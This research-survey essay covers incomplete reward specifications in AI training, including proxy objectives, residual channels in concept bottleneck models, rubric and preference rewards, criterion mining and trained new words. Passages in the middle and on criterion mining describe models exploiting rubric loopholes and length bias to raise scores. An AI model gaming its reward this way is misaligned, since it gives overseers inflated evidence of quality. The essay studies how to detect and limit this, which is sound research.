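Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a robot whose objective refers to the whole state of the world, including the attributes the proxy leaves out. If the robot must keep every unnamed attribute at its starting level, any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. An associate who had to keep one hour for readability would stop at nine hours of analysis. But it is hard to protect attributes nobody has listed. Researchers have instead tried to limit a system's overall effect on the world, though this can also prevent changes people want. For written answers, developers can add a score for overall preference to the rubric.

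People can also revise the proxy over time. Suppose an associate spends one hour on analysis and nine on readability, for a value of 4. Another hour on analysis would add more value than another hour on readability, so the firm rewards analysis. The associate shifts hours toward it, and the value rises until the split is even. If the associate overshoots to six hours on analysis and four on readability, the firm switches to rewarding readability. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such revisions keep improving the outcome if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond. Revising the proxy while also protecting the unnamed attributes leads to the best possible state, though this also requires diminishing returns.

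A short list can therefore be enough if people keep changing what is on it, and some developers do update rubrics during training. But the firm has to notice that readability is getting worse and be able to ask for it. If the senior lawyers have no word for a quality, they can't add it to the list.

### Contracts that leave things out

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare objectives for AI systems to contracts, which economists and legal scholars have long considered unavoidably incomplete. The parties cannot foresee every circumstance, describing the ones they do foresee is expensive, and a court may not be able to verify some of what they care about. They may also deliberately leave terms open, planning to renegotiate when they know more, much as the firm revises its rubric.

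Research on contracts also suggests that people should sometimes reward a measurable task less than they could. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the example of teachers, who may neglect creative problem-solving if their pay depends on standardized test scores, so a fixed salary can work better even though the scores are easy to measure. By the same logic, the firm might do better to leave an easily checked criterion, such as the number of cases a memo cites, out of its rubric.

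Contracts also work because people assume terms that are not written down. Suppose a company pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The worker walks around it, although the contract does not mention vases, because courts, employers and decent people all treat care for other people's property as part of the deal. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will require AI systems to consult such outside norms, as the worker does. They do not think designers could just write the norms down, because the right action depends on the situation. If the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, breaking the vase may be fine.

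Language models can now detect at least some of what a written list leaves out, which was a distant prospect in 2018. The three models in Mahmoud and colleagues' study usually preferred the original model's answers when they judged without the rubric. But the training used only the rubric score, so whatever they detected without the rubric had no effect on what the model learned.

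## Adding a channel for what the concepts miss

A developer who expects a list of concepts to be incomplete can also use other information in the decision, usually through a residual channel, whose contents have no human-given meaning. At the law firm, this could be a second score, learned from the senior lawyers' choices and combined with the rubric score. A memo could get a higher second score for being "well judged" before anyone had put that quality into words, but nobody could tell from the score which qualities had raised it.

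### Ways to connect the channel

The simplest design adds the two parts:

score = f(c) + r(x)

Here c is the list of concept scores, f is a readable rule such as a weighted sum, and r(x) is a number that a neural network computes from the whole memo. If a memo scores 0.80 on the named criteria and the channel adds 0.15, the firm can see that 0.15 of the 0.95 total has no stated reason.

A joint predictor feeds both parts into one network:

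score = f(c, r(x))

In this design, r(x) is usually a list of numbers. An unnamed quality can count toward the score only when the memo also has the right clause, but the score no longer splits into a named part and an unnamed part.

Concept embeddings put the channel inside the concepts. For each concept i, the model computes two lists of numbers from the input, pᵢ for when the concept is present and aᵢ for when it is absent, and mixes them according to the concept score:

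vᵢ = cᵢ × pᵢ(x) + (1 − cᵢ) × aᵢ(x)

A network then makes its prediction from the mixtures. The embedding for "recommends a course of action" can record how firm the recommendation is, but also something unrelated to recommendations.

Debot and Marra count a channel as residual even if it only sets the weights of the concepts or picks a logical rule to apply to them. Everything in the rule has a name, but the choice of rule is unexplained. Suppose a memo meets all five criteria and the channel picks the rule "approve if all five are met". Nobody can say why it didn't pick "approve if the first is met" or "always approve", which would also have approved the memo. By this standard, the network that sets ArmoRM's weights from the prompt is a residual channel too.

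### Switching the channel off

All these designs fit a single formula, in which z is the content of the channel and y is the answer:

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) × p(z | x) × p(y | c, z)

The sum runs over the possible values of c and z. To switch the channel off, Debot and Marra replace p(z | x) with a distribution p(z) that is the same for every input, such as the channel's average over the training data. The answer then depends on the input only through the concepts.

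Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which the model gives the same answer with the channel on and off. Suppose the score is 60 percent on 1,000 test cases. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far this figure is likely to be from the true one:

P(|measured − true| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

For 95 percent confidence, the right side must equal 0.05. With n = 1,000, this gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2,000), or about 0.043, so the true score lies between roughly 55.7 and 64.3 percent. Debot and Marra give a range of 58 to 62 percent, which would require about 4,600 cases.

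A high score can also be due to chance. If a model approves 90 percent of memos with the channel on and an independently chosen 90 percent with it off, the two sets of answers will still agree on 82 percent of memos on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The firm should therefore compare the score with the agreement expected by chance.

To reduce a model's reliance on the channel, Debot and Marra add a penalty during training:

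loss = errors in the answer + α × errors in the concepts + β × difference between the on and off predictions

A larger β pushes the model to make predictions that do not need the channel.

### Using a channel that is not needed

Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their channels, even when adding handwritten digits, where several could have computed the sum from the concepts alone. Ordinary training rewards correct answers whether they come from the concepts or the channel. With the penalty, the models that could combine concepts flexibly became accurate while barely using the channel, but models with a linear rule still needed it, as with XOR.

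Debot and Marra also used CelebA, a collection of 200,000 photographs of celebrities, to predict whether a person was male, young or attractive from concepts such as blond hair and a beard. The most accurate linear model trained with the penalty scored 84.75 percent, compared with 84.94 percent without it. In the model trained with the penalty, the largest weights for predicting "young" were on concepts such as gray hair, whereas many of the largest weights in the model without it were on unnamed numbers from the channel.

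A readable model is worth a loss as small as 0.19 points, though stronger penalties reduce accuracy further, and other tasks may need the channel more. The comparison shows that heavy use of a channel is poor evidence that the concepts are incomplete. A developer who wants to know how much the named concepts miss has to discourage use of the channel and measure how much accuracy falls.

### Why a correction may change nothing

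Suppose the firm's grader marks a memo as recommending a course of action, and a senior lawyer changes this to "no". The model computes the memo's score as 0.2c + 0.8r, and r has also learned to detect recommendations. Before the correction, c and r are both 1, so the score is 1. The correction changes c to 0, but r stays at 1 because the model computes it from the text, which has not changed. The score therefore drops only to 0.8.

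Zabounidis and colleagues measured this problem using the CIFAR-100 photographs, with the 20 superclasses as the concepts. They replaced either the predicted concepts or the channel's contents and recorded how often the model was right:

| Model | No change | Correct concepts | Random concepts | Random channel contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary channel | 60% | 72% | 59% | 2% |
| Channel penalized for repeating the concepts | 60% | 83% | 8% | 11% |

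Giving the first model another photograph's superclass barely affected its accuracy, so the channel must have held most of what the model needed. Correct concepts still raised its accuracy by 12 points, so a developer who tested only correct concepts might think the model relied on them.

The second model penalized mutual information between the channel and the concepts, which discouraged any kind of dependence between them. Penalizing only linear correlation hardly helped, giving 73 percent with correct concepts and 59 percent with random ones. Separating the channel from the concepts can reduce accuracy when the concepts are unreliable. On bird photographs with noisy labels, the mutual information penalty lowered accuracy from 76 to 73 percent.

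Debot and Marra argue that this separation is neither enough to make a model readable nor always necessary. A channel that repeats nothing from the concepts can still determine most answers using other information. And if the channel chooses which rule to apply to a complete set of concepts, making it independent of those concepts would make the choice random.

### Passing the correction on

Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, take the opposite approach. They let the channel depend on the concepts and use that dependence to update it when somebody makes a correction. For each input, their model predicts a joint normal distribution over the concept scores and the channel's numbers, including how they vary together. If a person corrects all the concepts to z_c, the channel's distribution changes to:

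new mean = μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (z_c − μ_c)

new covariance = Σ_rr − Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ Σ_cr

Here μ_c and μ_r are the original predictions for the concepts and the channel, Σ_cc and Σ_rr describe the variation within each, and Σ_rc and its transpose Σ_cr describe how the two vary together. With one concept and one channel number, the first formula becomes:

new mean = old mean + (covariance / variance of the concept) × (corrected score − predicted score)

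A score of 2 means a probability of about 88 percent, and −2 means about 12 percent. Suppose the model predicts 2 for "recommends a course of action" and the lawyer corrects it to −2. If the variance is 1 and the covariance is 0.8, the channel's mean falls by 3.2, for example from 1.5 to −1.7, which lowers the probability from 82 to 15 percent. If the covariance were zero, the channel would not change.

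Marcou and colleagues also train the model to give the right answer after a person has corrected every concept. They tested it on the bird photographs, keeping 22 of the 112 concepts, and on photographs of 50 kinds of animal, keeping 9 of 85. The table shows accuracy before any corrections.

| Model | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts only, modeled jointly | 49.0% | 68.4% |
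| Concept embeddings | 64.8% | 91.9% |
| Concepts and channel, modeled jointly | 68.2% | 91.8% |
| No concepts | 64.8% | 92.5% |

The channel recovered the accuracy that the short lists had lost, and corrections still worked. With all 22 bird concepts corrected, the new model's accuracy rose above 90 percent. A linear rule given only the true values of those concepts reached 84.9 percent, so the model was combining the corrections with information from the channel.

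The training seems to matter more than the formula when the channel is large. Marcou and colleagues increased the channel from 20 numbers to 500 and trained one version without the extra objective. This version still used the formula to update its channel, but correcting its concepts barely changed its accuracy. The version trained with the objective responded well to corrections at both sizes. No experiment used the objective without the formula, so the formula's own contribution is unclear. Marcou and colleagues acknowledge that the formula has little effect if the model learns only a weak covariance between the concepts and the channel.

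Using a correlation to update the channel can also introduce errors. For example, memos that recommend a course of action may usually show good judgment in other ways. If so, when the lawyer marks the recommendation as missing, the model will also lower its estimate of those other qualities, even for a memo that has them.

### A language model with named and unnamed parts

Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, applies this design to a whole language model. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls it the largest publicly available language model built to be interpretable. Its technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), describes a layer just before the output that splits the score of each possible next token (a word or part of a word) into three parts:

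score of a token = named concepts + discovered concepts + residual

The model has 33,732 named concepts, which developers labeled in the training text with the help of language models. It also has 101,196 discovered concepts, which it learned without labels to represent what the named ones miss. The residual is whatever neither group reproduces. Developers can see how much each concept contributed to a token and can strengthen or suppress that concept.

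On average, the named and discovered concepts together supply 87.6 percent of the total size of the contributions. This figure does not show how much the named concepts supply on their own, and the discovered concepts have no human-given meaning when the model learns them. A small residual can also decide the outcome. Suppose the concepts give two possible tokens 7 points each, while the residual adds 1 point to one and subtracts 1 from the other. The concepts then supply 7/8, or 87.5 percent, of the total size of the contributions to each token, but the residual alone determines which token scores higher. Debot and Marra's test of switching the channel off would reveal this.

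When the developers removed the residual from a smaller trial model, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, leveled off at about 31 percent instead of 36. Guessing gives 25 percent. So even a very large set of concepts left out something useful. Part of the reason was that the developers stored the discovered concepts in compressed form to save memory, which in another trial lowered the concepts' share of the contributions from about 90 to 80 percent. These results show that the design works on a large scale for predicting text, but they don't measure how much of a person's preferences it would capture.

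### Adding a preference score to a rubric

In training a language model, a rubric can cover what people can name, and a reward model trained on people's choices can serve as the channel for the rest. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines three kinds of score. Rubric criteria cover a prompt's specific requirements, and a score for the whole response covers relevance, coherence and trade-offs that separate criteria miss. A program checks strict requirements such as word limits, which an overall score can get wrong.

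Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) compared such combinations in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* by training Qwen3-4B on chat prompts. They grouped the rubric criteria into five qualities, including factual reliability and communication style. The table shows results on Arena-Hard v2.0, a test of open-ended chat, averaged over the last third of training.

| Reward used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 61.75 |
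| Rubric | 67.41 |
| Rubric, with each quality counting equally | 72.46 |
| Preference score | 77.08 |
| Rubric plus preference score | 78.12 |
| Rubric plus the part of the preference score it does not predict | 79.58 |

The preference score alone beat the rubric by 9.67 points, and adding the rubric to it gained only about one more point. This gap overstates how much the rubric was missing, because much of the rubric's weakness came from how it combined its verdicts. Qualities with many heavily weighted criteria had dominated the original total. Giving the five qualities equal influence closed about half of the gap without adding any information about people's preferences.

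The test may also favor the preference score, because Arena-Hard uses a language model to compare whole answers. This is closer to what a preference model predicts than to what a rubric checks.

The best result came from removing the overlap between the two rewards, so that training did not reward the same quality twice. Xia and colleagues predict the preference score from the rubric scores with a linear regression and keep the remainder:

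added reward = (preference score − prediction from the rubric) / τ

Dividing the remainder by its standard deviation, τ, puts it on the same scale as the other parts. This carries a risk that the paper does not discuss. If the rubric predicts 96 percent of the variation in a standardized preference score, τ is 0.2, so the method multiplies the remainder by five. The less the preference score adds to the rubric, the more the method magnifies what it adds, including errors. The method still improved on the simple sum by 1.46 points, but it was tested only in chat, because ready-made preference models for science and medicine are scarce.

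### Unspoken wants and unspoken biases

A higher score does not show that the channel adds only things people would want. The unstated part of a person's judgment can itself have two parts:

value(y) = stated(y) + wanted(y) + unwanted(y) + noise

For the senior lawyers, the wanted part might be the sense that a memo's author has handled such disputes before. The unwanted part might be a preference for long documents, which may also have affected the lawyers in JudgmentBench. The senior lawyers mention neither, but both affect their choices.

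A model that learns from those choices can at best recover the sum of the two parts. Take any property d(y) of a memo, such as a bonus for length. Moving it from one part to the other leaves the sum unchanged:

(wanted + d) + (unwanted − d) = wanted + unwanted

In one version the lawyers value length, and in the other length misleads them. Both versions predict exactly the same choices, so the firm cannot tell which is right by collecting more choices, using a larger model or making the channel more accurate.

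Removing the part of a preference score that the rubric already explains can leave a remainder with a larger share of bias. Suppose that 60 percent of the variation in the score matches the rubric, 20 percent comes from unnamed qualities the lawyers want, and 20 percent from biases. If these parts are uncorrelated, biases account for a fifth of the variation in the whole score but half of the variation in the remainder. Xia and colleagues' comparison of combined rewards does not include answer length, so it cannot rule out that some of the gain came from length bias.

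Named concepts can hide biases as well. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes a concept labeled "sports" that also contains information about gender. A developer could predict exactly what strengthening or weakening this concept would do and still be wrong about what it represents. But a person who understands the label can at least check the concept against examples, whereas a residual channel has no label to check.

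### Limiting the channel

Debot and Marra's penalty makes a model use the channel less, but it does not favor what people want over their biases. It favors whatever best predicts the recorded choices. If length predicts the lawyers' choices better than good judgment does, the penalty may remove the good judgment first.

A cap on the channel at least makes its influence predictable. Suppose the channel can add between 0 and 0.1 to a rubric score, much like the tenth that Nagl would allow examiners for overall impression. A memo that leads by more than 0.1 on the rubric will always win, but the channel still decides every tie, and ties can be common among good memos. Once the answers of a model trained on this score meet every criterion, the model can raise its score only by optimizing the unreadable channel.

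If the firm already knows about a bias, such as one toward length, it can deal with it more directly. It could add length to the regression that Xia and colleagues use, which would remove anything length predicts linearly from the added reward. Like the corrections for spurious cues, this could also remove some real quality, and it would not help with a bias nobody has thought of.

Some developers avoid the problem by leaving out the channel. Laguna and colleagues restrict their reward model to named concepts. *Open Rubric System* (2026) objects that a learned score compresses many different preferences into one number. It instead has a language model compare answers criterion by criterion, using written principles that people can edit, and combines the results outside the model. Leaving out the channel removes one way for unspoken biases to affect the result, although they can still affect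 how the language model applies each criterion. It also leaves no separate way to account for unspoken wants.

### Auditing the channel

Switching the channel on and off also makes it easy to find cases worth reading. If switching it off changes the winner in 50 of 1,000 pairs of memos, the senior lawyers can read those 50 and say whether the change was an improvement. They should not know which memo the channel favored, but even then they may repeat their own bias.

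Other methods are used to find what the channel responds to. *reward-lens* (2026) adapts tools for studying the inner workings of language models to reward models. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the score from sparse autoencoder features like Movva's, and the resulting model outperformed conventional reward models. Developers can inspect these features and change their weights. If a feature tracked length, for example, a developer could reduce its weight without changing the others.

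*RewardExplainer* (2026) works on reward models without such features. It compares responses that received higher and lower rewards and proposes a description of what made the difference, such as explicit structure or supporting details. It then tests the description by adding the behavior to a response to see whether the reward rises and removing it to see whether the reward falls, which provides better evidence than the description's plausibility alone.

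Even a perfect audit would show only what the channel rewards. If adding two pages of background raises a memo's score, somebody still has to decide whether the firm wants longer memos. Once the lawyers have a description of the behavior, they can decide, for example by comparing memos that differ only in that respect and discussing whether they stand by their choices. They may disagree, or defend a habit because it is familiar. Some of what the channel rewards may also fit no description they have, so they would need a new concept before they could decide whether they want it.

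## Adding new concepts to the vocabulary

The other remedy for an incomplete list is to name some of what it misses as new features. The law firm could also teach these features to its associates. Often people already have the words and only need to notice the difference. In other cases they may need a new word.

### Finding criteria by comparing answers

Rezaei and colleagues, who gave the example of the two unequal answers about carbon dioxide, built a method that looks for missing criteria during training. Each training prompt starts with a rubric written by people. The method then repeats these steps:

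1. The model in training and an earlier version of it each write answers to the prompt.
2. A second language model, o3-mini, compares eight pairs of answers, one from each version. It looks for differences that the rubric does not cover and turns the useful ones into weighted criteria.
3. It merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. Training continues with the old and new criteria together.

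The prompt also tells o3-mini to look for answers that exploit loopholes in the rubric, so a bad habit that appears halfway through training can get its own criterion. This automates the repeated revision that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend, with a language model in place of the firm.

The method improved a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, on every benchmark tested. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers with those of a reference model, the win rate was 46.4 percent after training on the human rubrics alone and 55.0 percent with the added criteria. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, accuracy rose from 36.2 to 38.1 percent. Comparing answers was important, because the AlpacaEval win rate was only 48.1 percent when o3-mini proposed criteria after seeing one answer at a time.

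Much of the AlpacaEval gain may come from longer answers. After a standard correction for length, the win rate rose only from 28.0 to 30.4 percent, and the untrained model had scored 28.2.

No person chose the new criteria, so they cover only what o3-mini could notice and put into words. Common themes were reproducibility, practicality and clear organization, which all have ordinary names. The method fills gaps in a rubric, but it has not been shown to find anything like the quality that the senior lawyers can point to but not describe.

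### A limit on the error from unlisted criteria

Rezaei and colleagues also prove a limit on how far an incomplete rubric can mislead training. At each step, training changes the model in the direction that raises the reward fastest, called the gradient. If the true reward is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria and the rubric contains only some of them, then:

size of the error in the gradient ≤ S × (total weight of the unlisted criteria)

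S measures how strongly the probabilities of the model's answers respond to changes in its parameters. The proof has three steps:

1. For any answer, the true reward minus the rubric score equals the sum of the unlisted criteria that the answer meets, each multiplied by its weight.
2. Each verdict is 0 or 1, so this difference cannot be larger than the total unlisted weight.
3. The error in the gradient is an average of these differences, each multiplied by the gradient of that answer's log probability. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average cannot exceed S times the largest possible difference.

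If the unlisted criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1, the limit on the error is 6S, and adding the criterion with weight 3 lowers it to 3S. The actual error may be much smaller. An unlisted criterion that every answer already meets causes no error, because it raises all the rewards equally.

The result assumes that the listed criteria have their true weights. If o3-mini gives a weight of 5 to a criterion that deserves 1, adding the criterion increases the error in its weight from 1 to 4, which can make training worse. The proof also doesn't show that anyone could put the unlisted criteria into words.

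### Mining criteria from people's choices

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, start from choices that people have already made. They used about 36,600 pairs of answers with a recorded preference. For each pair, a language model proposed criteria that the preferred answer met better than the rejected one. After merging and pruning, the bank held 1,024 criteria. To compare two answers, the method computes:

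margin = α₁w₁z₁ + α₂w₂z₂ + … + αₙwₙzₙ

Each z records which answer does better on a criterion and by how much, and w is the criterion's general importance. As in ArmoRM, a small network sets the weights α from the prompt alone, and most of them are zero. A positive margin favors the first answer.

After each round of fitting, the method finds pairs that the margin ranks incorrectly or only barely correctly. A language model writes more inferior answers that are hard to tell from the preferred ones, then proposes criteria to distinguish the two. The name comes from support vector machines, a classification method in which the cases nearest the boundary determine its position.

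The judge scored 82.8 percent with the mined criteria on RubricBench, the collection of difficult pairs on which human rubrics had far outperformed model-written ones. It scored 59.0 percent with rubrics it wrote itself and 83.1 percent with the human rubrics. Asking what distinguishes two answers worked better than the more usual question of what makes a good answer, which produced criteria that reached only 73.5 percent.

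The weights mattered even more. Giving the selected criteria equal weights lowered accuracy to 64.3 percent. Dawes found that equal weights work well, but his features all helped to predict the same outcome, whereas in RubricBench a single criterion often decides between two answers. The top criterion alone, chosen without seeing either answer, reached 81.5 percent.

The mined and human criteria disagreed on 26.8 percent of the pairs, close to the 28 percent expected if their mistakes were independent. Each list therefore seems to catch much of what the other misses, though some of the disagreement may come from an inconsistent judge. In one case, a user asked for a polished version of a personal statement. The mined criteria favored a neat list of suggestions over the rewritten text because none of them covered whether the response had done the task, although anyone could have written such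 a criterion.

### Asking people which features matter

The firm could also ask the lawyers directly. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied this with imaginary mushrooms that varied in texture, color, shape, height, weight and smell. People said which of two mushrooms they preferred, which one was better on each feature, and which features had mattered.

The method assumes that any feature a person doesn't mention didn't affect their choice. If someone mentions only color and shape, the computer can swap the two mushrooms' weights and assume the preference stays the same. Swapping the four unmentioned features in every combination can turn one answer into 16 comparisons. Models trained this way learned accurate rewards from fewer examples, especially when only one feature mattered.

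The experiment is a weak test of whether people know what they want, because the researchers taught the 36 participants a rule for calculating each mushroom's tastiness. Participants could report the features in a rule they had just applied, which is much easier than explaining why a memo sounds experienced.

When people cannot fully explain their preferences, the assumption about unmentioned features can help or hurt. If the senior lawyers never mention length, swapping lengths teaches the model to ignore it, which removes a bias they might disown. But the same step would also teach the model to ignore a quality they value but have no word for. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that some preferences may not divide into features at all, as when a person simply prefers a football to a basketball.

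### Inferring a missing feature from a demonstration

A person can also show what they want. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, developed a method called ALGAE for robots. In one task, a robot arm must carry coffee across a table without passing over a laptop, but its reward says nothing about laptops:

1. A person demonstrates a good path, and the robot plans the best path under its current reward.
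2. A language model compares the two paths and suggests one feature that explains the difference, such as distance from the laptop.
3. It writes code to measure that feature, and the robot relearns its weights from the demonstrations.
4. If the robot's new path still differs too much from the demonstration, the process repeats.

On a scale where 1 is the best possible path and 0 the worst, ALGAE scored 0.93 when the researchers moved the laptop to a new place. When the language model instead generated the full list of features at the start, the score was 0.54, partly because many of those features were irrelevant. But when the robot had to avoid a person who had moved, ALGAE scored 0.53, the same as a language model that wrote the whole reward without a demonstration.

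In the simulations, the researchers used the true features to decide when to stop, which is impossible when the preference is unknown. They also acknowledge that ALGAE works only when the language model's predictions match what the person wants. For example, a model trained on text about spilled coffee can easily guess "distance from the laptop."

### Concepts the other person may not have

All these methods can misread a choice if the chooser sees the situation differently. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that people and AI systems need to share concepts before anyone can align their values. An earlier paper, *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023), illustrates the problem with Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building she doesn't know is unlocked,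 so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows it is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

The proposed solution is to infer what Alice wants and how she understands the city together. Rane and colleagues give a limit on how much performance can differ between a system that does this and one that does not:

difference in performance ≤ D × R × γ / (1 − γ)²

D measures how much Alice's beliefs about the effects of her actions differ from the truth, from 0 to 2. R is the largest reward available in one step, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. At γ = 0.9, the limit is 90 × D × R. But total reward then lies between −10R and 10R, so no two systems can differ by more than 20R, and the limit is informative only when D is below about 0.22. A small D guarantees a small error, but a large D does not prove that the error is large.

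In simulations of small mazes based on Alice's problem, the ordinary method confidently inferred the wrong preference when the simulated person did not know about the shortcuts. The joint method inferred the right preference, even though the person had reached the preferred goal in only one of three mazes. When 100 people judged the same paths, their answers were closer to the joint method's than to the ordinary method's.

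So a junior lawyer at the firm who chooses the first memo may share the senior lawyers' values but not see what they see in the second. Training a reward model on that choice would then teach it to ignore a quality the junior might value after learning to recognize it.

### Training a new word into a model

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* proposes inventing words for concepts that people and machines do not share, both to convey human concepts to machines and to convey machine concepts to people. A useful word has to be general enough to apply often and specific enough to be informative. The paper accepts that a longer description in existing words might also work, but points out that a short word is easier than a paragraph to combine with other words, as in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

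A language model has an embedding, or list of numbers, for each word or part of a word. To teach the model a new word, developers add a new embedding and change nothing else:

1. They start the new embedding as a copy of an existing word's.
2. They add the new word to ordinary prompts, as in "Give me a ___ answer."
3. They pair each prompt with an answer that has the desired property and one that does not.
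4. They adjust only the new embedding, so that the word makes the first kind of answer more likely.

The model behaves exactly as before whenever the prompt does not contain the new word. In one early test, a Gemma model asked to guess a number from 1 to 9 nearly always chose 5 or 7, so it found a randomly chosen number only about 20 percent of the time, even with 100 guesses. Random guessing would find it 69 percent of the time within ten guesses. A word trained to mean "different from before" made the guesses much more varied.

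Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained new words for seven properties, including flattery, brevity and wrong answers. On average, a new word moved the model 92 percent of the way from its normal behavior to that of the training examples. They also trained a word for answers to which a stronger model assigns higher probability, a property with no everyday name. With the new word, the model produced such answers 67 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent when the prompt contained five examples instead.

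When a property already has a name, a new word may add little. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, compared new words with plain English instructions on another model, Mistral 7B:

| Method | Short answers | Answers for children |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 94.8% | 85.7% |
| One new word | 95.5% | 69.2% |
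| Both new words together | 84.5% | 23.4% |

The percentages measure how much of the distance to the training examples each method covered. Combining the words worked badly for the children's answers, although being able to combine words is one of the main reasons to invent them. Hewitt and colleagues had more success when they trained several words together on examples with more than one property.

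### "Lack" as a word for brevity

When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of a word they had trained to produce one-sentence answers, one of its suggestions was "lack". Asking the original model for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The request also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. They call such words machine-only synonyms because people see words that seem unrelated in meaning, but the words have a consistent effect on models.

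However, nobody tested how people interpret "a lack answer". They might also guess that something should be missing. An unusual request may itself shorten answers, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because asking for "a text answer" moved answers 60 percent of the way to one sentence, while asking for "a record answer" did not move them any closer.

Some of the other synonyms may be left over from the start of training. The new word for answers that use "like" a lot began as a copy of "single", and the model's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". Using these synonyms in a prompt had almost no effect. A model's description of a new word can therefore be wrong, so the researchers test each description by putting it in a prompt in place of the word.

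Longer descriptions did much better than synonyms, covering 83 percent of the distance on average. But this test shows only that a model can use the description, and a person might not be able to. If the firm trained a word on the senior lawyers' choices, the word might mean good judgment, length or both. Until a trainee can recognize what it means, the word works like a labeled residual channel.

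The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* cites a study that extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters, all world champions in some form of the game. The study shows that such teaching is possible, but the grandmasters were unusually well prepared to learn, so it doesn't show that the teaching would work for most people. As a simpler approach, the firm could show its trainee some memos that have the quality and some that lack it, name the quality, and then repeat the test with ten new memos.

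### Whether naming changes the preference

Once the senior lawyers have a name for the quality, they may start looking for it and give it more weight. Rane and colleagues hold that the concepts people are using affect what they value, and even what they can value. The poster study, in which writing down reasons changed people's choices and left them less satisfied, suggests that putting things into words can also do harm.

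A preference can change without being distorted. If Alice learns that the building is unlocked, she will start going to the bakery, and her new choices will reflect what she wanted all along. A lawyer who learns to notice a hidden risk in memos may likewise choose better. To test whether a new word improves or distorts its lawyers' choices, the firm could teach the word to half of them and have everyone compare the same memos before the lesson, just after it and a month later. If the choices of those who learned the word changed and then drifted back, the word had probably only drawn their attention for a while. If the change lasted, the firm would still have to ask whether the lawyers endorsed it.

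### When more criteria stop helping

Adding criteria often brings diminishing returns. Sun and colleagues found that accuracy on RubricBench stayed between 81.2 and 82.8 percent as they varied the number of criteria per prompt from one to twelve. Spangher and colleagues estimated that undiscovered criteria would add little to their lists, but criteria from other methods often added more than estimated.

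Performance can level off without leaving a gap. On three broader benchmarks, the mined criteria averaged 87.2 percent, compared with 90.3 for Skywork, an ordinary reward model that doesn't use a list of criteria. Nearly all of the difference came from the two safety categories, and without them the averages were 89.1 and 89.2. Only 33 of the 1,024 mined criteria concerned safety, because the training data contained few choices about when to refuse a request, whereas Skywork was trained on preference data made for that purpose. More safety examples might close this gap without new vocabulary. But these benchmarks largely test things like mathematics, facts and following instructions, so we can learn little from them about stories, where the evidence for an articulability gap is stronger.

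On RubricBench, both the mined and the human criteria led to the wrong answer in 42 pairs. Sun and colleagues attribute 19 of these to a judge that could not apply the criteria reliably, five to probable mistakes in the recorded choices, and the other 18 to taste, for which there was no checkable criterion. Showing these 18 pairs to more people would help separate personal quirks from shared preferences, and the pairs they agreed on would be a good place to look for a new word.
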